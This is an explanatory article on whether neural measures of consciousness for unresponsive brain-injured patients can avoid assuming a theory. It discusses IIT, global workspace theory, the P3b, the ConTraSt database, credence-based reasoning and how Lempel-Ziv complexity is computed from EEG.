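# Theory-neutral measures of consciousness: can a neural metric be chosen without assuming a theory?

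## What would it mean for a measure of consciousness to be theory-neutral?

Some people who survive a severe brain injury open their eyes again but do not speak, follow instructions or communicate in any other way. Their doctors cannot ask them whether they feel anything, but can record their brain activity. A neural metric is a number that researchers compute from such a recording and use as evidence about consciousness. Many metrics come from a particular theory of what consciousness is, and no theory is generally accepted. A metric that doctors could use without accepting any one theory would therefore be useful. The usual term for such a metric is "theory-neutral", although people do not all mean the same thing by it.

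In some of these patients, brain recordings have picked up responses that bedside examination missed. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports on 353 adults at six centres with disorders of consciousness, which are conditions after brain injury in which awareness is absent, reduced or uncertain. At the bedside, 241 of them gave no observable response to spoken commands. Researchers asked these patients to do a mental task, such as imagining a game of tennis, while recording their brain activity with functional MRI (which tracks blood flow) or EEG (which uses electrodes on the scalp). Sixty of the 241, or 25%, showed brain activity that fitted the instruction. A little over half of the sixty had already shown some slight sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The others had been diagnosed as being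 in a coma or vegetative state.

A positive result of this kind is hard to dismiss, but a negative result is only weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. Of the 112 patients in the study who did respond to commands at the bedside, more than 60% showed no response on the brain recordings. The task requires language, short-term memory and minutes of sustained attention, any of which a conscious person may have lost. Neural metrics are meant to help here because many of them don't require the patient to do anything. Some measure the brain's spontaneous activity, and others measure its response to a magnetic pulse. These metrics do distinguish wakefulness from sleep and anaesthesia, but according to *A three-component dynamical index of consciousness-related neural organisation*, the field still lacks a robustly validated index of conscious level.

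### What a metric is supposed to detect

The target is phenomenal consciousness, which means having any experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be the subject. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, contrast it with access consciousness, the functions that consciousness makes possible, such as reasoning, deliberate control and verbal report. These functions are much easier to study, and researchers have mostly focused on them. The distinction matters in practice for unresponsive patients, because an injury may have removed the functions but left the experience.

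A metric may also aim to measure either global states or contents of phenomenal consciousness. A global state is an overall condition, such as wakefulness, dreaming or anaesthesia. A content is a particular experience, such as a headache or the smell of coffee. Many writers call global states "levels" of consciousness, but Seth and Bayne (2022), in *Theories of consciousness*, use "global states" because the term leaves open whether these conditions can be ordered on a single scale. Dreaming may differ from sedation in several respects, with neither simply "more conscious" than the other. Anyone who reads a single number as a quantity of consciousness assumes that such a scale exists.

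A neural correlate of consciousness differs from a test for consciousness, though one recording can serve as both. Seth and Bayne define the correlate of a conscious state as the minimal set of neural events that are jointly sufficient for it. Researchers look for correlates mainly in people who can say what they experience. A test is used to judge whether someone is conscious when that is in doubt. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues assess a test by its specificity, or how rarely it passes an unconscious subject, and its sensitivity, or how rarely it misses a conscious one. Both depend on the population. For example, following a command is good evidence of consciousness in a human patient but poor evidence in a computer program.

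A good test of consciousness need not pick out the neural correlate of consciousness. A patient who imagines tennis on request gives convincing evidence of consciousness, even though the task involves far more of the brain than the minimum that experience requires. A correlate also does not automatically yield a good test. Even if some pattern of activity is sufficient for experience in healthy volunteers, a damaged brain without that pattern might still have experience, because another pattern might also be sufficient.

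### Two theories and the metrics that suit them

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi originated, starts from properties that its proponents believe every experience has. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), every experience exists for the one who has it, and is specific, unitary, definite and structured. The theorists turn each property into a causal requirement on the physical system, which must be able to affect itself, as a whole, in a specific way. On this theory, consciousness is the system's integrated cause-effect structure, and its quantity is Φ (phi), which is roughly how much the whole specifies beyond what its parts specify separately.

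Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, and Seth and Bayne describe it as infeasible to measure except in simple model systems, so researchers use substitutes. Many of these are based on an early form of IIT, which *Integrated information theory* (2026) recounts. In that version, an experience is integrated because the subject has it as a whole, and differentiated because it is one of a vast repertoire of possible experiences. Brain activity should then show both features together. Someone who accepts IIT will therefore want a metric that is high only when both are present. They also have a reason to disturb the brain and track the effects, since the theory is about causal power rather than activity as such. They will expect the important signals mainly at the back of the cortex.

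Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) starts from the function of consciousness. It derives from "blackboard" designs in computer science, in which many specialised processors exchange information through one shared store. According to GNWT, a content becomes conscious when a widespread network of neurons, in which the prefrontal cortex is prominent, broadcasts it and so makes it available for memory, reasoning and report. Content enters this workspace abruptly. Once a signal passes a threshold, feedback between brain regions amplifies and sustains it, which proponents call ignition. They attribute the loss of consciousness under anaesthesia to a breakdown in communication between the frontal and parietal regions that act as hubs.

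The metrics that suit GNWT therefore detect late, widespread responses to a stimulus, or the sharing of information over long distances in the brain. One candidate is the P3b, a positive voltage that appears in the EEG roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. Bayne and colleagues describe a P3b test in which the subject hears several sequences of sounds, each ending in a sound that differs from the rest, and then a sequence whose last sound does not differ. That final sequence contains no odd sound, so a late response to it suggests that the subject has kept track of the pattern across sequences.

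Suppose an injury has destroyed much of a patient's prefrontal cortex but spared the back of the brain. A proponent of IIT can expect experience to survive, while a proponent of GNWT has good reason to doubt it. If one metric relies on frontal signals and another on posterior ones, choosing between them can amount to choosing between the theories. Experiments have not made that choice easy. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity from 256 people looking at pictures, and their results challenged both theories. They did not find the lasting synchronisation within the posterior cortex that IIT predicts, and the prefrontal cortex mostly lacked the second ignition that GNWT predicts when a picture disappears.

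### Four claims under one name

Ferrante and colleagues also call the researchers who collected and analysed their data "theory-neutral", meaning that they were not proponents of either theory. That is a fact about people. When someone says it of a metric, they may be making any of four claims:

- Origin: nobody derived the metric from a theory of consciousness.
- Formula: the calculation contains no concept that belongs to such a theory.
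- Validation: the case for trusting the metric does not depend on a theory being true.
- Interpretation: a person can say what a result means for the patient without accepting a theory.

A measure can be more neutral in its interpretation than in its origin. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how incompressible the brain's EEG response to a magnetic pulse is. Its origin is not neutral, because IIT was its initial inspiration, as Bayne and colleagues report. But Seth and Bayne stress that PCI is not equivalent to IIT's Φ, and that other theories are compatible with its correlation with global states of consciousness. A workspace theorist can therefore take a low value as a sign of unconsciousness without accepting IIT.

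Calculating the P3b requires little more than averaging voltages at a certain delay after a stimulus, and does not involve the idea of a workspace. But Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, cite it as a measure that researchers have justified by its fit with global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). That justification makes the validation theory-dependent, even though the formula is neutral. Someone could instead defend the P3b purely by its agreement with what people report, and then its validation would not rest on GNWT, at least not openly. So whether a metric's validation is neutral depends on the argument for the metric as much as on the metric itself.

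Origin seems the least important of the four to a doctor. A metric conceived during work on IIT may track consciousness well for reasons unrelated to IIT, and a metric that didn't come from any theory may be worthless. Validation matters much more, because an error there affects every patient tested.

Interpretation is harder to judge because the same result can be used to draw weaker or stronger conclusions. A doctor needs no theory of consciousness to say that a patient's value lies within the range of healthy people who are awake. To conclude that the patient is probably conscious, the doctor must assume that the value means the same in an injured brain as in a healthy one. Concluding that the patient's experience is about as rich as a healthy person's requires further assumptions. A claim of neutrality may therefore hold for the first conclusion but fail for the other two.

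A metric can be neutral between some theories and not others. IIT and GNWT get most of the attention, but Cleeremans and colleagues cite a recent review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Some of the theories that Seth and Bayne survey locate the mechanisms of consciousness in the brainstem and deny that it needs the cortex. A metric of cortical activity might be neutral between IIT and GNWT but still assume that the brainstem theories are false. Neutrality across every position anyone has held is probably too much to ask of any measurement. It is more reasonable to ask that a metric not depend on the points over which the serious contenders disagree, though people will differ about which contenders are serious.

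### Birch's three approaches

The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses "theory-neutral" more strictly. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) considers how to find out whether an animal such as a bee is conscious, and sorts the possible methods by how much theory they assume. A theory-heavy approach applies a complete theory of human consciousness to the animal. A theory-neutral approach leaves such theories aside and relies on analogy, using similarities between humans and animals in behaviour, function and anatomy. A theory-light approach adopts one modest assumption that many rival theories can share.

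Birch thinks that the theory-neutral approach cannot avoid theory. He examines a principle from the philosopher Michael Tye: if pain causes a certain behaviour in humans, we may infer that it causes the same behaviour in an animal, unless we have a specific reason not to. But a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus, and so can a rat's spinal cord after surgeons have disconnected it from the brain. Birch does not rule out that these are conscious, but he thinks it credulous to infer it from the behaviour alone. Blocking the inference in the right cases requires a view about which differences matter. Any view on whether the lack of a cortex matters, for example, draws on some idea of what consciousness requires, which is already a piece of theory. Birch calls this the inescapability of theory.

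Birch's own proposal is theory-light. It rests on the facilitation hypothesis, the idea that conscious perception of a stimulus makes a cluster of mental abilities easier to use on that stimulus than unconscious perception does. One candidate ability is trace conditioning. A person hears a tone and, a second later, feels a puff of air on the eye. In the experiments that Birch cites, people learned to blink at the right moment only if they were aware of how the tone and the puff were related. Other candidates are rapidly relearning a reversed association and linking what one sense detects with what another does. If the abilities in the cluster appear and disappear together in an animal, as they do in humans when an experimenter hides a stimulus from awareness, the case that the animal is conscious is stronger.

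The hypothesis excludes the view that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition. Birch argues that the hypothesis is compatible with all currently popular theories, including IIT and workspace theory, though their supporters would disagree about which abilities belong in the cluster.

Birch's "theory-neutral" is thus narrower than the broader sense, in which a metric is neutral if its user need not accept any particular theory. His term applies to a whole method of inquiry, and it excludes even an assumption that every major rival theory would accept. A metric whose justification used the facilitation hypothesis would count as theory-light for Birch, but it would be neutral in the broader sense because a doctor could still use it without choosing between IIT and GNWT. Bayne and Shea relate his scheme to measurement by equating his theory-neutral approach with what they call the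 correlational strategy, which accepts a new measure because it agrees with ordinary signs of consciousness such as report. Their own strategy, which treats consciousness as a natural kind (a group of properties that occur together for a common underlying reason), counts as theory-light.

Birch's argument needs some care when applied to patients. He devised his theory-light approach for animals whose brains differ greatly from ours, and for that reason he gives neural correlates no significant role in it. In humans, a researcher can compare the same person's brain awake and under deep anaesthesia without first deciding whether lacking a cortex matters. But with an injured brain, the researcher must judge whether the injury has changed only the signal or also what the signal indicates. Birch's argument suggests that this judgement will draw on some view of what consciousness needs.

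### Neural correlates as common ground

The search for neural correlates of consciousness is the closest the field has come to a neutral starting point. Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for it in 1990. In a typical experiment, researchers show people the same stimulus many times, under conditions in which they notice it only some of the time, and compare brain activity when they do and do not notice it. Seth and Bayne hold that the programme was useful because the idea of a correlate is relatively theory-neutral, so researchers who disagreed about theory or metaphysics could still share a language and method.

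The results partly support them. Without first settling on a theory, researchers have broadly agreed that the cerebellum is not involved in consciousness in the way that the thalamus and cortex are, even though it has far more neurons than both together. IIT theorists have since explained this by pointing to the cerebellum's architecture, which integrates little information, and workspace theorists can reply that the cerebellum does not implement a workspace. The programme has also eliminated candidates. Cleeremans and colleagues note that, because of the evidence, fewer researchers now favour the once popular idea that consciousness is uniquely linked to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second.

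But a correlation does not show whether the activity is part of the basis of experience, a precondition for it, or a consequence of it. Seth and Bayne give this as a main reason why researchers have turned from correlates to theories. The usual example is activity in the prefrontal cortex, which many studies have found to be greater when people consciously perceive a stimulus than when they do not. Supporters of GNWT cite this as evidence for their theory. Supporters of IIT reply that the activity comes from thinking about the experience and reporting it, and they point out that prefrontal activity tends to be weaker in experiments that require no report. Both sides can accept the recordings but disagree about whether report is a fair guide to consciousness, which is partly a disagreement about the theories themselves.

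Seth and Bayne's remedy is to make an empirically validated theory the primary goal of consciousness science. That is a reasonable goal for explaining consciousness, but a doctor could detect consciousness using a signal that merely accompanies it, provided the signal comes and goes with experience in the patients who need the test. If the prefrontal signal depends on the ability to report, it could vanish in those patients while they are still conscious.

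## Why not take the measure from the best available theory?

A doctor with an unresponsive patient could pick the best-supported theory of consciousness and measure whatever consciousness is according to that theory. Medicine often works this way. Doctors trust a blood test for a hormone partly because they understand what the hormone does. For consciousness, people have objected that the theories are too disputed to rely on, that a theory's own measure cannot test it fairly, and that some theorists change the meaning of "consciousness" to suit what they can measure. Some of these objections are much stronger than others, and there is also a serious argument that testing for consciousness is impossible without a theory.

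### The argument from disagreement

The simplest objection is that a measure derived from a theory is good evidence of consciousness only if the theory is true, and no theory of consciousness is generally accepted. If both claims are right, the measure is as disputed as the theory.

The second premise is secure. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, count about two dozen viable theories and doubt that these will converge, because the theorists are not all trying to explain the same thing. They cite a review of the literature from 2007 to 2017 that found at least 29 theories, each with its own working definition of consciousness. They compare the field to nuclear physics, where several incompatible models of the atomic nucleus coexist. But consciousness researchers have not agreed on what to measure, whereas nuclear physicists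 agree on what to measure, where and how, and disagree only about what the results mean.

The first premise is weaker. A measure may come from a theory and later gain support that does not depend on it. Negro and Mudrik argue in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases* that someone who rejects IIT, which inspired PCI, could still endorse PCI because of its success with patients. The argument from disagreement therefore counts only against measures whose only support is a theory.

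Disagreement does not show that any particular theory is wrong. A doctor who had studied the evidence and was fairly confident of one theory might reasonably give weight to its measure. But an equally well-informed doctor at another hospital might be confident of a different theory and reach the opposite verdict about the same patient.

### Testing a theory with its own measure

A different problem arises when researchers use a measure to test the theory it came from. Suppose they want to know whether a global workspace is active whenever a sleeping person is conscious. They play sounds to sleepers and count as conscious only those who produce a P3b, the late EEG wave that many workspace theorists have linked to conscious perception. They then report that every conscious sleeper showed signs of an active workspace. They could not have found anything else, because they used the same wave as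 evidence of both consciousness and an active workspace.

The researchers could avoid this by waking the sleepers and asking whether they had been dreaming. Some sleepers might report dreams without having produced a P3b, which would be evidence against the theory. GNWT and IIT both partly failed such tests when Ferrante and colleagues compared them. So the reasoning is circular when researchers use the measure to decide who is conscious, and a measure derived from a theory is harmless if they decide that some other way.

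A theory can also influence results less directly, by affecting whom researchers study, what task they set and which signals they analyse. Each of these choices could make a result that favours the theory more likely, though none guarantees it.

### What the ConTraSt database shows

In *The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) database*, Yaron, Melloni and colleagues (2021) looked for this kind of influence across the field. They searched for papers that named one of four theories or cited its key publications. Besides GNWT and IIT, these were recurrent processing theory, which attributes consciousness to feedback loops between lower and higher brain areas, and higher-order theory, which attributes it to the brain's representations of its own states. They kept only papers that used a neuroscientific technique and interpreted the results in light of at least one of the four theories.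 This left 365 papers published between 2001 and 2019, which reported 412 experiments.

Yaron coded each experiment by hand, and Mudrik resolved the doubtful cases. The codes covered the people studied, the task, the stimuli, the recording technique, the kind of analysis, the findings and the conclusion about each theory. The team recorded every conclusion as the paper stated it. For example, if a paper presented very early brain activity as support for GNWT, they recorded it as support, even though GNWT predicts late activity.

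Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory. While 35% were designed to test a theory's predictions, in 41% a theory came up only in the discussion of the results. Just 7% tested the predictions of more than one theory.

The team then trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict from an experiment's methods alone whether it supported GNWT, IIT or recurrent processing theory. They left out higher-order theory because only 12 experiments discussed it. They trained the program on 411 experiments, used it to make a yes-or-no prediction for each theory about the remaining one, and repeated this for all 412. The predictions were right about 80% of the time. Guessing from how often experiments supported each theory would have been right about 68% of the time, so knowing the methods added almost 13 percentage points, which is a real effect but a smaller one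 than "80% accuracy" suggests on its own.

The design choice most informative about which theory an experiment supported was whether it studied global states or particular contents. Of the experiments that supported IIT, 79% compared global states, while 73% of those that supported GNWT and 97% of those that supported recurrent processing theory studied particular contents. The next most informative choice was whether participants had to report what they experienced. No report was required in 85% of the experiments that supported IIT, but one was required in 58% of those that supported GNWT.

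Yaron and colleagues allow for two explanations of these figures. Researchers may choose methods that favour their theory, perhaps without realising it, or they may have different interests, so that people who favour IIT study sleep and people who favour GNWT study vision. When Yaron and colleagues analysed state and content experiments separately, most of the effect disappeared. Among state experiments, neither the type of experiment nor the recording technique predicted the supported theory better than chance. Among content experiments, the technique gave 63% accuracy against a chance level of 57%, and the type of experiment gave no reliable improvement. There may have been too few experiments to detect a bias within each group. Still, most metrics for unresponsive patients concern global states, and the database contains no clear evidence of bias among the experiments most relevant to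 those metrics.

The findings look more worrying. Together, they implicate almost the entire brain in conscious perception. When the team sorted the brain-imaging results by the theory they supported, they got four quite different maps, each largely matching its theory's predictions. Timing followed a similar pattern. Among experiments designed to test a theory, those supporting GNWT found the relevant activity at 340 milliseconds on average, and those supporting recurrent processing theory found it at 228 milliseconds.

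Some of this match results from how the experiments were sorted. An experiment that found only early activity would be less likely to count as support for GNWT, so the experiments that did support it were bound to show later activity on average. Experiments designed to test a theory were also more likely than the others to challenge one, which would be surprising if researchers simply designed experiments to confirm their views.

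The database also cannot show whether a given experiment would have come out differently with other methods. It excludes experiments that no one had interpreted in terms of the four theories, so it offers no comparison with research that ignored them. The team left it to others to check how reliable the original findings were and whether they supported the conclusions drawn from them, and no such reanalysis seems to have appeared. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues point out that much of the evidence proposed for theories of consciousness has never been independently assessed, a problem they describe as akin to a replication crisis.

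### The rise and decline of the P3b

To evoke a P3b, researchers typically present a run of identical stimuli with an occasional different one, and ask people to count the different ones or press a button for each one. They average the EEG over many trials so that unrelated activity cancels out. This leaves a broad wave, strongest over the top and back of the head. The P3b belongs to a family of waves called the P300, and many papers use the two names interchangeably.

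Workspace theorists had good reason to be interested in this wave. In many experiments it was large when people said they had seen a stimulus, and small or absent when they said they had not. It is also late and widespread, as GNWT predicts.

The tone-sequence test that Bayne and colleagues describe applies this idea to patients. It is usually called the local-global test, though Negro and Mudrik call it the global detection test. An odd tone at the end of a sequence is a local irregularity. The brain responds to it within about 200 milliseconds and can do so even when the person is not paying attention. A sequence that lacks the expected odd tone is a global irregularity, and a late P300 response indicates that the patient has detected it.

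The inference from that wave to consciousness assumes that the wave shows the patient detected the irregularity, that detection requires the brain to integrate information globally, and that global integration indicates consciousness. Negro and Mudrik say that the test relies on GNWT for the last of these assumptions. Someone who rejected GNWT could argue instead that people ordinarily have to be conscious to notice a pattern that unfolds over many seconds. Researchers have also used the test on fetuses, for whom that argument is much weaker because fetuses can't report what they noticed.

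The case for the P3b as a signature of consciousness weakened when researchers stopped asking people to report what they perceived. Cohen (2024) notes that both the P3b and activation across frontal and parietal regions have disappeared in such "no-report" experiments. In the 2020 experiment that Cohen cites for the P3b, observers reported what they perceived on only half of the trials, and a robust P3b appeared on those trials but not on the others. In other experiments, people noticed stimuli that they did not need for their task, and the P3b appeared only when a stimulus mattered to the task. The most likely explanation is that the P3b reflects something people do with a perception, such as preparing a response, rather than the perception itself.

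Researchers infer that people consciously see the stimuli even when they aren't reporting, because they see them clearly when they do report. Researchers can't check this by asking people at the time, since that would turn the trial into one with a report. But anyone who denies it has to accept that a clearly visible picture disappears from experience whenever the viewer doesn't have to answer a question about it, which is hard to believe.

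No-report experiments may also remove too little. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues explain that critics have pointed out that researchers cannot stop people from thinking about what they see. The activity that remains in a no-report experiment may therefore not be due to experience alone. This objection does not support the P3b as a measure of consciousness, because if people were thinking about the stimuli, they did so without producing a P3b.

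A P3b in the local-global test is still evidence that the patient followed the pattern, but its absence is poor evidence of unconsciousness, because a patient might hear every tone and do nothing further with them. It is also hard in practice to decide what counts as a P3b. Researchers reported P3 components at anything from 130 to 908 milliseconds across the experiments in the ConTraSt database.

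GNWT still stands, although the P3b has lost its status as the theory's signature. The theory's proponents once treated the P300 as a clear marker of consciousness but, according to Yaron and colleagues, have become more hesitant. Yaron and colleagues regard the link as an auxiliary prediction, which proponents can drop without abandoning the theory's central claim. That is reasonable for the theorists, but a hospital that had adopted the P3b because of GNWT would have lost much of its reason for trusting a negative result.

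### Redefining the target

A defender of such measures could avoid the problem by saying that "consciousness" means global availability. If people do nothing with a perception, it is then less clear that they are conscious of it in the relevant sense. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider proposed something close to this in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), suggesting that the word covers two kinds of information processing. C1 is the selection of information for global broadcasting, which makes it available for computation and report. C2 is the brain's monitoring of its own processing (often called metacognition), which gives rise to a sense of being certain or mistaken.

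This is the replacement strategy, which swaps a question about experience for one about functions that researchers know how to test. Its advantages are that C1 and C2 are clearer than "what it is like" and that both matter to patients. A doctor would want to know whether a patient can retain and use information, whatever the answer implies about experience.

But a family that asks whether a patient can feel pain is asking about experience. If "conscious" means "has C1", then a patient without C1 is unconscious by definition, and no discovery about pain could change that. Critics of the 2017 paper raised a similar objection, that finding out whether machines are conscious requires asking whether they have subjective experiences.

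Defining consciousness as global availability also settles a scientific dispute without evidence. In a classic experiment by George Sperling, people glimpse a grid of letters and feel that they have seen them all, but can name only three to five. If a cue picks out one row just after the letters vanish, they can still name letters from that row, without knowing in advance which row it will be. The philosopher Ned Block concludes that people experience more than they can access. His opponents reply that the other letters were processed only unconsciously until the cue came. Researchers still disagree and have devised further experiments to settle the question. In one that Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues describe, people could report a continuous background noise only once it had stopped, though they had supposedly been hearing it all along. Under this definition, Block is wrong whatever these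 experiments find.

Workspace theorists can propose that experience *is* global availability, as chemists found that water is H₂O. This hypothesis could be false, and the evidence about report and the P3b would bear on it. Those who use the replacement strategy go wrong only when they treat the hypothesis as a definition and then present the measure as a test for experience.

### If the theory falls

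In September 2023, a group of researchers posted an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, a more fundamental challenge than an unfavourable experiment. More than 100 academics have put their names to the charge. According to The New York Times (2025), the critics argued that the experiment by Ferrante and colleagues had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. They also objected that if every system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be conscious to some degree. They made their case at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025.

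The theory's defenders replied in the same journal. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) argued that IIT accounts for consciousness in testable terms and has decades of conceptual, mathematical and empirical work behind it. They wrote that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact", and argued that the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant approach, computational functionalism, which holds that being conscious is a matter of carrying out the right computations. In a third article, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge and tried to draw constructive lessons from the quarrel.

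The implication that plants are conscious may be a reason to doubt IIT, but it is not a reason to call the theory unscientific. The complaint about testing is more serious, because an experiment could confirm one of IIT's predictions about the human cortex without supporting its claim that consciousness is integrated cause-effect structure. However, a theory whose core is hard to test can still lead researchers to useful predictions.

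Doctors have little reason to wait for the dispute over theories of consciousness to be settled. According to *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (Boly, 2026), the PCI is moving towards clinical use. If a hospital trusts it because IIT is true, every successful criticism of IIT is a reason to stop using it. But the hospital could instead trust it because its results have matched patients' later recovery, and that reason holds whether or not IIT is true. This seems the best practical argument for a neutral measure. It assumes that the measure's record is good and was established without relying on IIT, both of which have to be shown separately for each measure.

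### The case for theory-heavy testing

A measure's record seems a safer basis for trust than a theory until the measure disagrees with the ordinary signs of consciousness, since people trusted it because it agreed with them. Suppose a measure has matched the reports of every healthy volunteer, and then gives a high value in a patient who shows no sign of awareness. Either the patient is conscious without showing it, or the measure is wrong. The earlier cases can't settle which, because in all of them the measure and the signs agreed. Someone who knew why the measure tracks consciousness could say whether the reason still applied to this patient's brain, but knowing why requires at least part of a theory.

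Unfamiliar systems pose the same problem more severely. Many tests depend on features that a new kind of subject may lack. Negro and Mudrik give the example of a test that checks whether patients' sniffing changes when they smell something pleasant or unpleasant, which would not work on a typical computer because it has no nose. Adapting a test to a very different system requires knowing which features are essential to consciousness and which just happen to accompany it in humans. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues argue that for artificial intelligence, accumulating tests that merely correlate with consciousness is not enough, and that a test that really measured it would require an understanding of how consciousness arises.

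A theory might also justify concluding that consciousness is absent, which ordinary signs rarely do. Finding a marker, an observable feature that makes consciousness more probable, supports the view that a patient is conscious, but not finding one may mean little. If a theory showed that some feature was necessary for consciousness, anything without that feature could not be conscious. *Can a marker approach exclude?* explains a limit to this: if different kinds of brain can produce consciousness in different ways, a theory based on humans may identify only what is necessary in humans.

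The usual reply is that we do not know which theory is true. De Weerd (2024) answers in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness* that a researcher can use theories without fully accepting any of them, by giving each a degree of confidence, or credence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely as not to be conscious, and gives some theory a 40% chance of being true. If the theory is true, a positive result on its measure makes consciousness 95% probable. If it is false, the result is uninformative and the probability stays at 50%. Provided the result does not change the doctor's confidence in the theory, the overall probability is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50%, or 68%.

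The disputed theory's measure has given the doctor some information, but less than the theory's supporters would claim. Now suppose that the result is negative and that, if the theory is true, this lowers the probability of consciousness to 5%. A supporter of the theory would call the patient almost certainly unconscious, but for a doctor who allows that the theory may be wrong, the same calculation gives a 32% chance of consciousness. This answers the argument from disagreement fairly well, since disagreement becomes a reason to discount a theory's measure rather than ignore it.

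De Weerd also uses the credence-based approach to answer two objections about animals. Birch argues that theory-heavy tests face a dilemma. If a test requires everything that accompanies consciousness in humans, a bee will fail it whether or not it is conscious. If the test requires less, the human evidence no longer shows that passing it is enough for consciousness. The philosopher Henry Shevlin asks how specifically to describe what a theory requires. "Broadcasting information to many processes" could describe a human brain or a very simple device, depending on what counts as broadcasting and how many processes are needed. De Weerd thinks both objections rest on a mistaken view of what a theory-heavy approach must involve. A researcher using credences does not have to choose a single cut-off and can treat a close match to the human case as stronger evidence than a loose one.

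The defence of theory-heavy testing is strongest when a metric is the only evidence, as with a patient who can neither move nor follow instructions. It is weaker for many other patients, because one ordinary sign can sometimes overrule another. Bodien and colleagues, for example, found patients whose responses to instructions showed up only on a brain recording. Accepting that these patients were conscious did not require IIT or GNWT, only the assumption that a person who imagines playing tennis on request has understood the request and is conscious.

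Even then, the doctor in the example needs a source for the 95% figure. One problem de Weerd leaves open is how to calibrate the likelihoods attached to markers that come from theories. The natural way is to count how often a marker appears in subjects known to be conscious and in subjects known not to be. In those cases ordinary signs already show whether the subject is conscious, so the theory-heavy tester also has to start from ordinary signs. The theory adds a reason to expect the same figures to hold in a badly injured brain, but that reason is only as good as the theory.

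## How are neural metrics computed, and where do assumptions enter?

The values researchers use to calibrate a measure depend on how they process the recordings. Some processing choices are purely technical, but others favour one theory of consciousness over another, even when the metric did not come from a theory.

Lempel-Ziv complexity is a good metric to start with because it can be worked out by hand. It counts the distinct patterns needed to rebuild a sequence, and researchers use it to measure how diverse a signal is. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced it in 1976 to study strings of zeros and ones. According to Information Dynamics' *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity* (2019), their ideas later formed the basis of zip file compression, and researchers have applied the method to EEG for more than 20 years.

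### Turning a brain signal into zeros and ones

An EEG recording is a list of voltages for each electrode, usually with hundreds of readings per second. The researcher first chooses which electrodes to use and how long a stretch to analyse. These choices vary widely. *Individual stability of single-channel EEG measures over one year in healthy adults* describes a stretch of 4,096 readings, while *Neural complexity EEG biomarkers of rapid and post-rapid ketamine effects* describes one of 25,000 readings, or 100 seconds.

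The researcher then filters the signal to remove fluctuations that are too slow or too fast to be of interest, and sets a threshold. Readings at or above the threshold become 1s, and the rest become 0s.

Suppose that eight readings are 4, 6, 4, 6, 12, 14, 12 and 14 microvolts. Their mean and median are both 9, so marking each reading above that threshold as 1 and the rest as 0 gives 00001111. If a filter first removed the slow rise halfway through, the remaining signal would alternate, and the same rule would give 01010101. The researcher's choice of filter therefore determines whether the string records the slow change or the fast one.

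The threshold is usually the median or the mean, and only the median is chosen so that half the symbols are ones. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) apply the mean to each channel's amplitude, which is how strongly the signal is fluctuating at each moment, rather than to its voltage. They combine the channels into one string by listing every channel's symbol at the first moment, then at the second, and so on. Their score therefore falls when channels have similar signals, as well as when the signal repeats over time.

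### Counting the patterns

The 1976 rule divides the 16-symbol string 0001101001000101 into pieces from left to right, ending each piece as soon as it forms a pattern that has not appeared earlier.

| Piece | Why it ends there |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first symbol is always new. |
| 001 | 0 and 00 have already appeared, but 001 has not. |
| 10 | 1 has already appeared, but 10 has not. |
| 100 | 10 has already appeared, but 100 has not. |
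| 1000 | 100 has already appeared, but 1000 has not. |
| 101 | The string runs out. |

The pattern 00 counts as having appeared because the string begins with 00, and an earlier match may overlap the piece being built. The last piece, 101, is not new, since it also occurs at the fifth to seventh symbols, but by convention the leftover counts as a pattern, which brings the total to six.

An alternating string of the same length, 0101010101010101, has only three patterns. The first 0 and the first 1 are new, and everything after them copies what came before, so it forms a single leftover piece.

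Longer strings contain more patterns, so researchers normalise the count. A common formula is c·log₂(n)/n, where c is the number of patterns and n is the length of the string. Here n is 16 and log₂(16) is 4. The first string scores 6 × 4/16, or 1.5, and the alternating string scores 3 × 4/16, or 0.75.

The scores of 1.5 and 0.75 are so high, the latter for a string that only repeats, because the strings are short. Papers often describe this score as running from 0 to 1, but the formula divides the count by n/log₂(n), which is a true ceiling only for infinitely long strings. Nearly everything at the start of a string is new, so patterns accumulate quickly, and 16 symbols are too few for this to average out. An alternating string of 4,096 symbols would still have three patterns and would score about 0.009.

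The formula for the ceiling becomes accurate very slowly as strings get longer. Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues calculate in *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (2013) that a correction term in the formula is still 0.1 for a string of 4 × 10⁵⁰ symbols. Scores above 1 are therefore possible in any real recording, and researchers should compare only scores from strings of equal length. Some researchers instead divide by the count for a randomly shuffled copy of the same signal, which also corrects for unequal numbers of zeros and ones.

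The score also depends on the counting rule. *Beyond Typical Strings* (2026) describes a 1978 version in which each piece only has to differ from the previous pieces, not from every stretch of the string so far. This version divides the first string into 0, 00, 1, 10, 100, 1000 and 101, and the alternating string into 0, 1, 01, 010, 10, 101 and 0101. Both now have seven pieces, so the metric no longer distinguishes them at this length. It would distinguish longer strings of these two kinds, but scores from the two rules are not interchangeable.

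### Diversity and disorder

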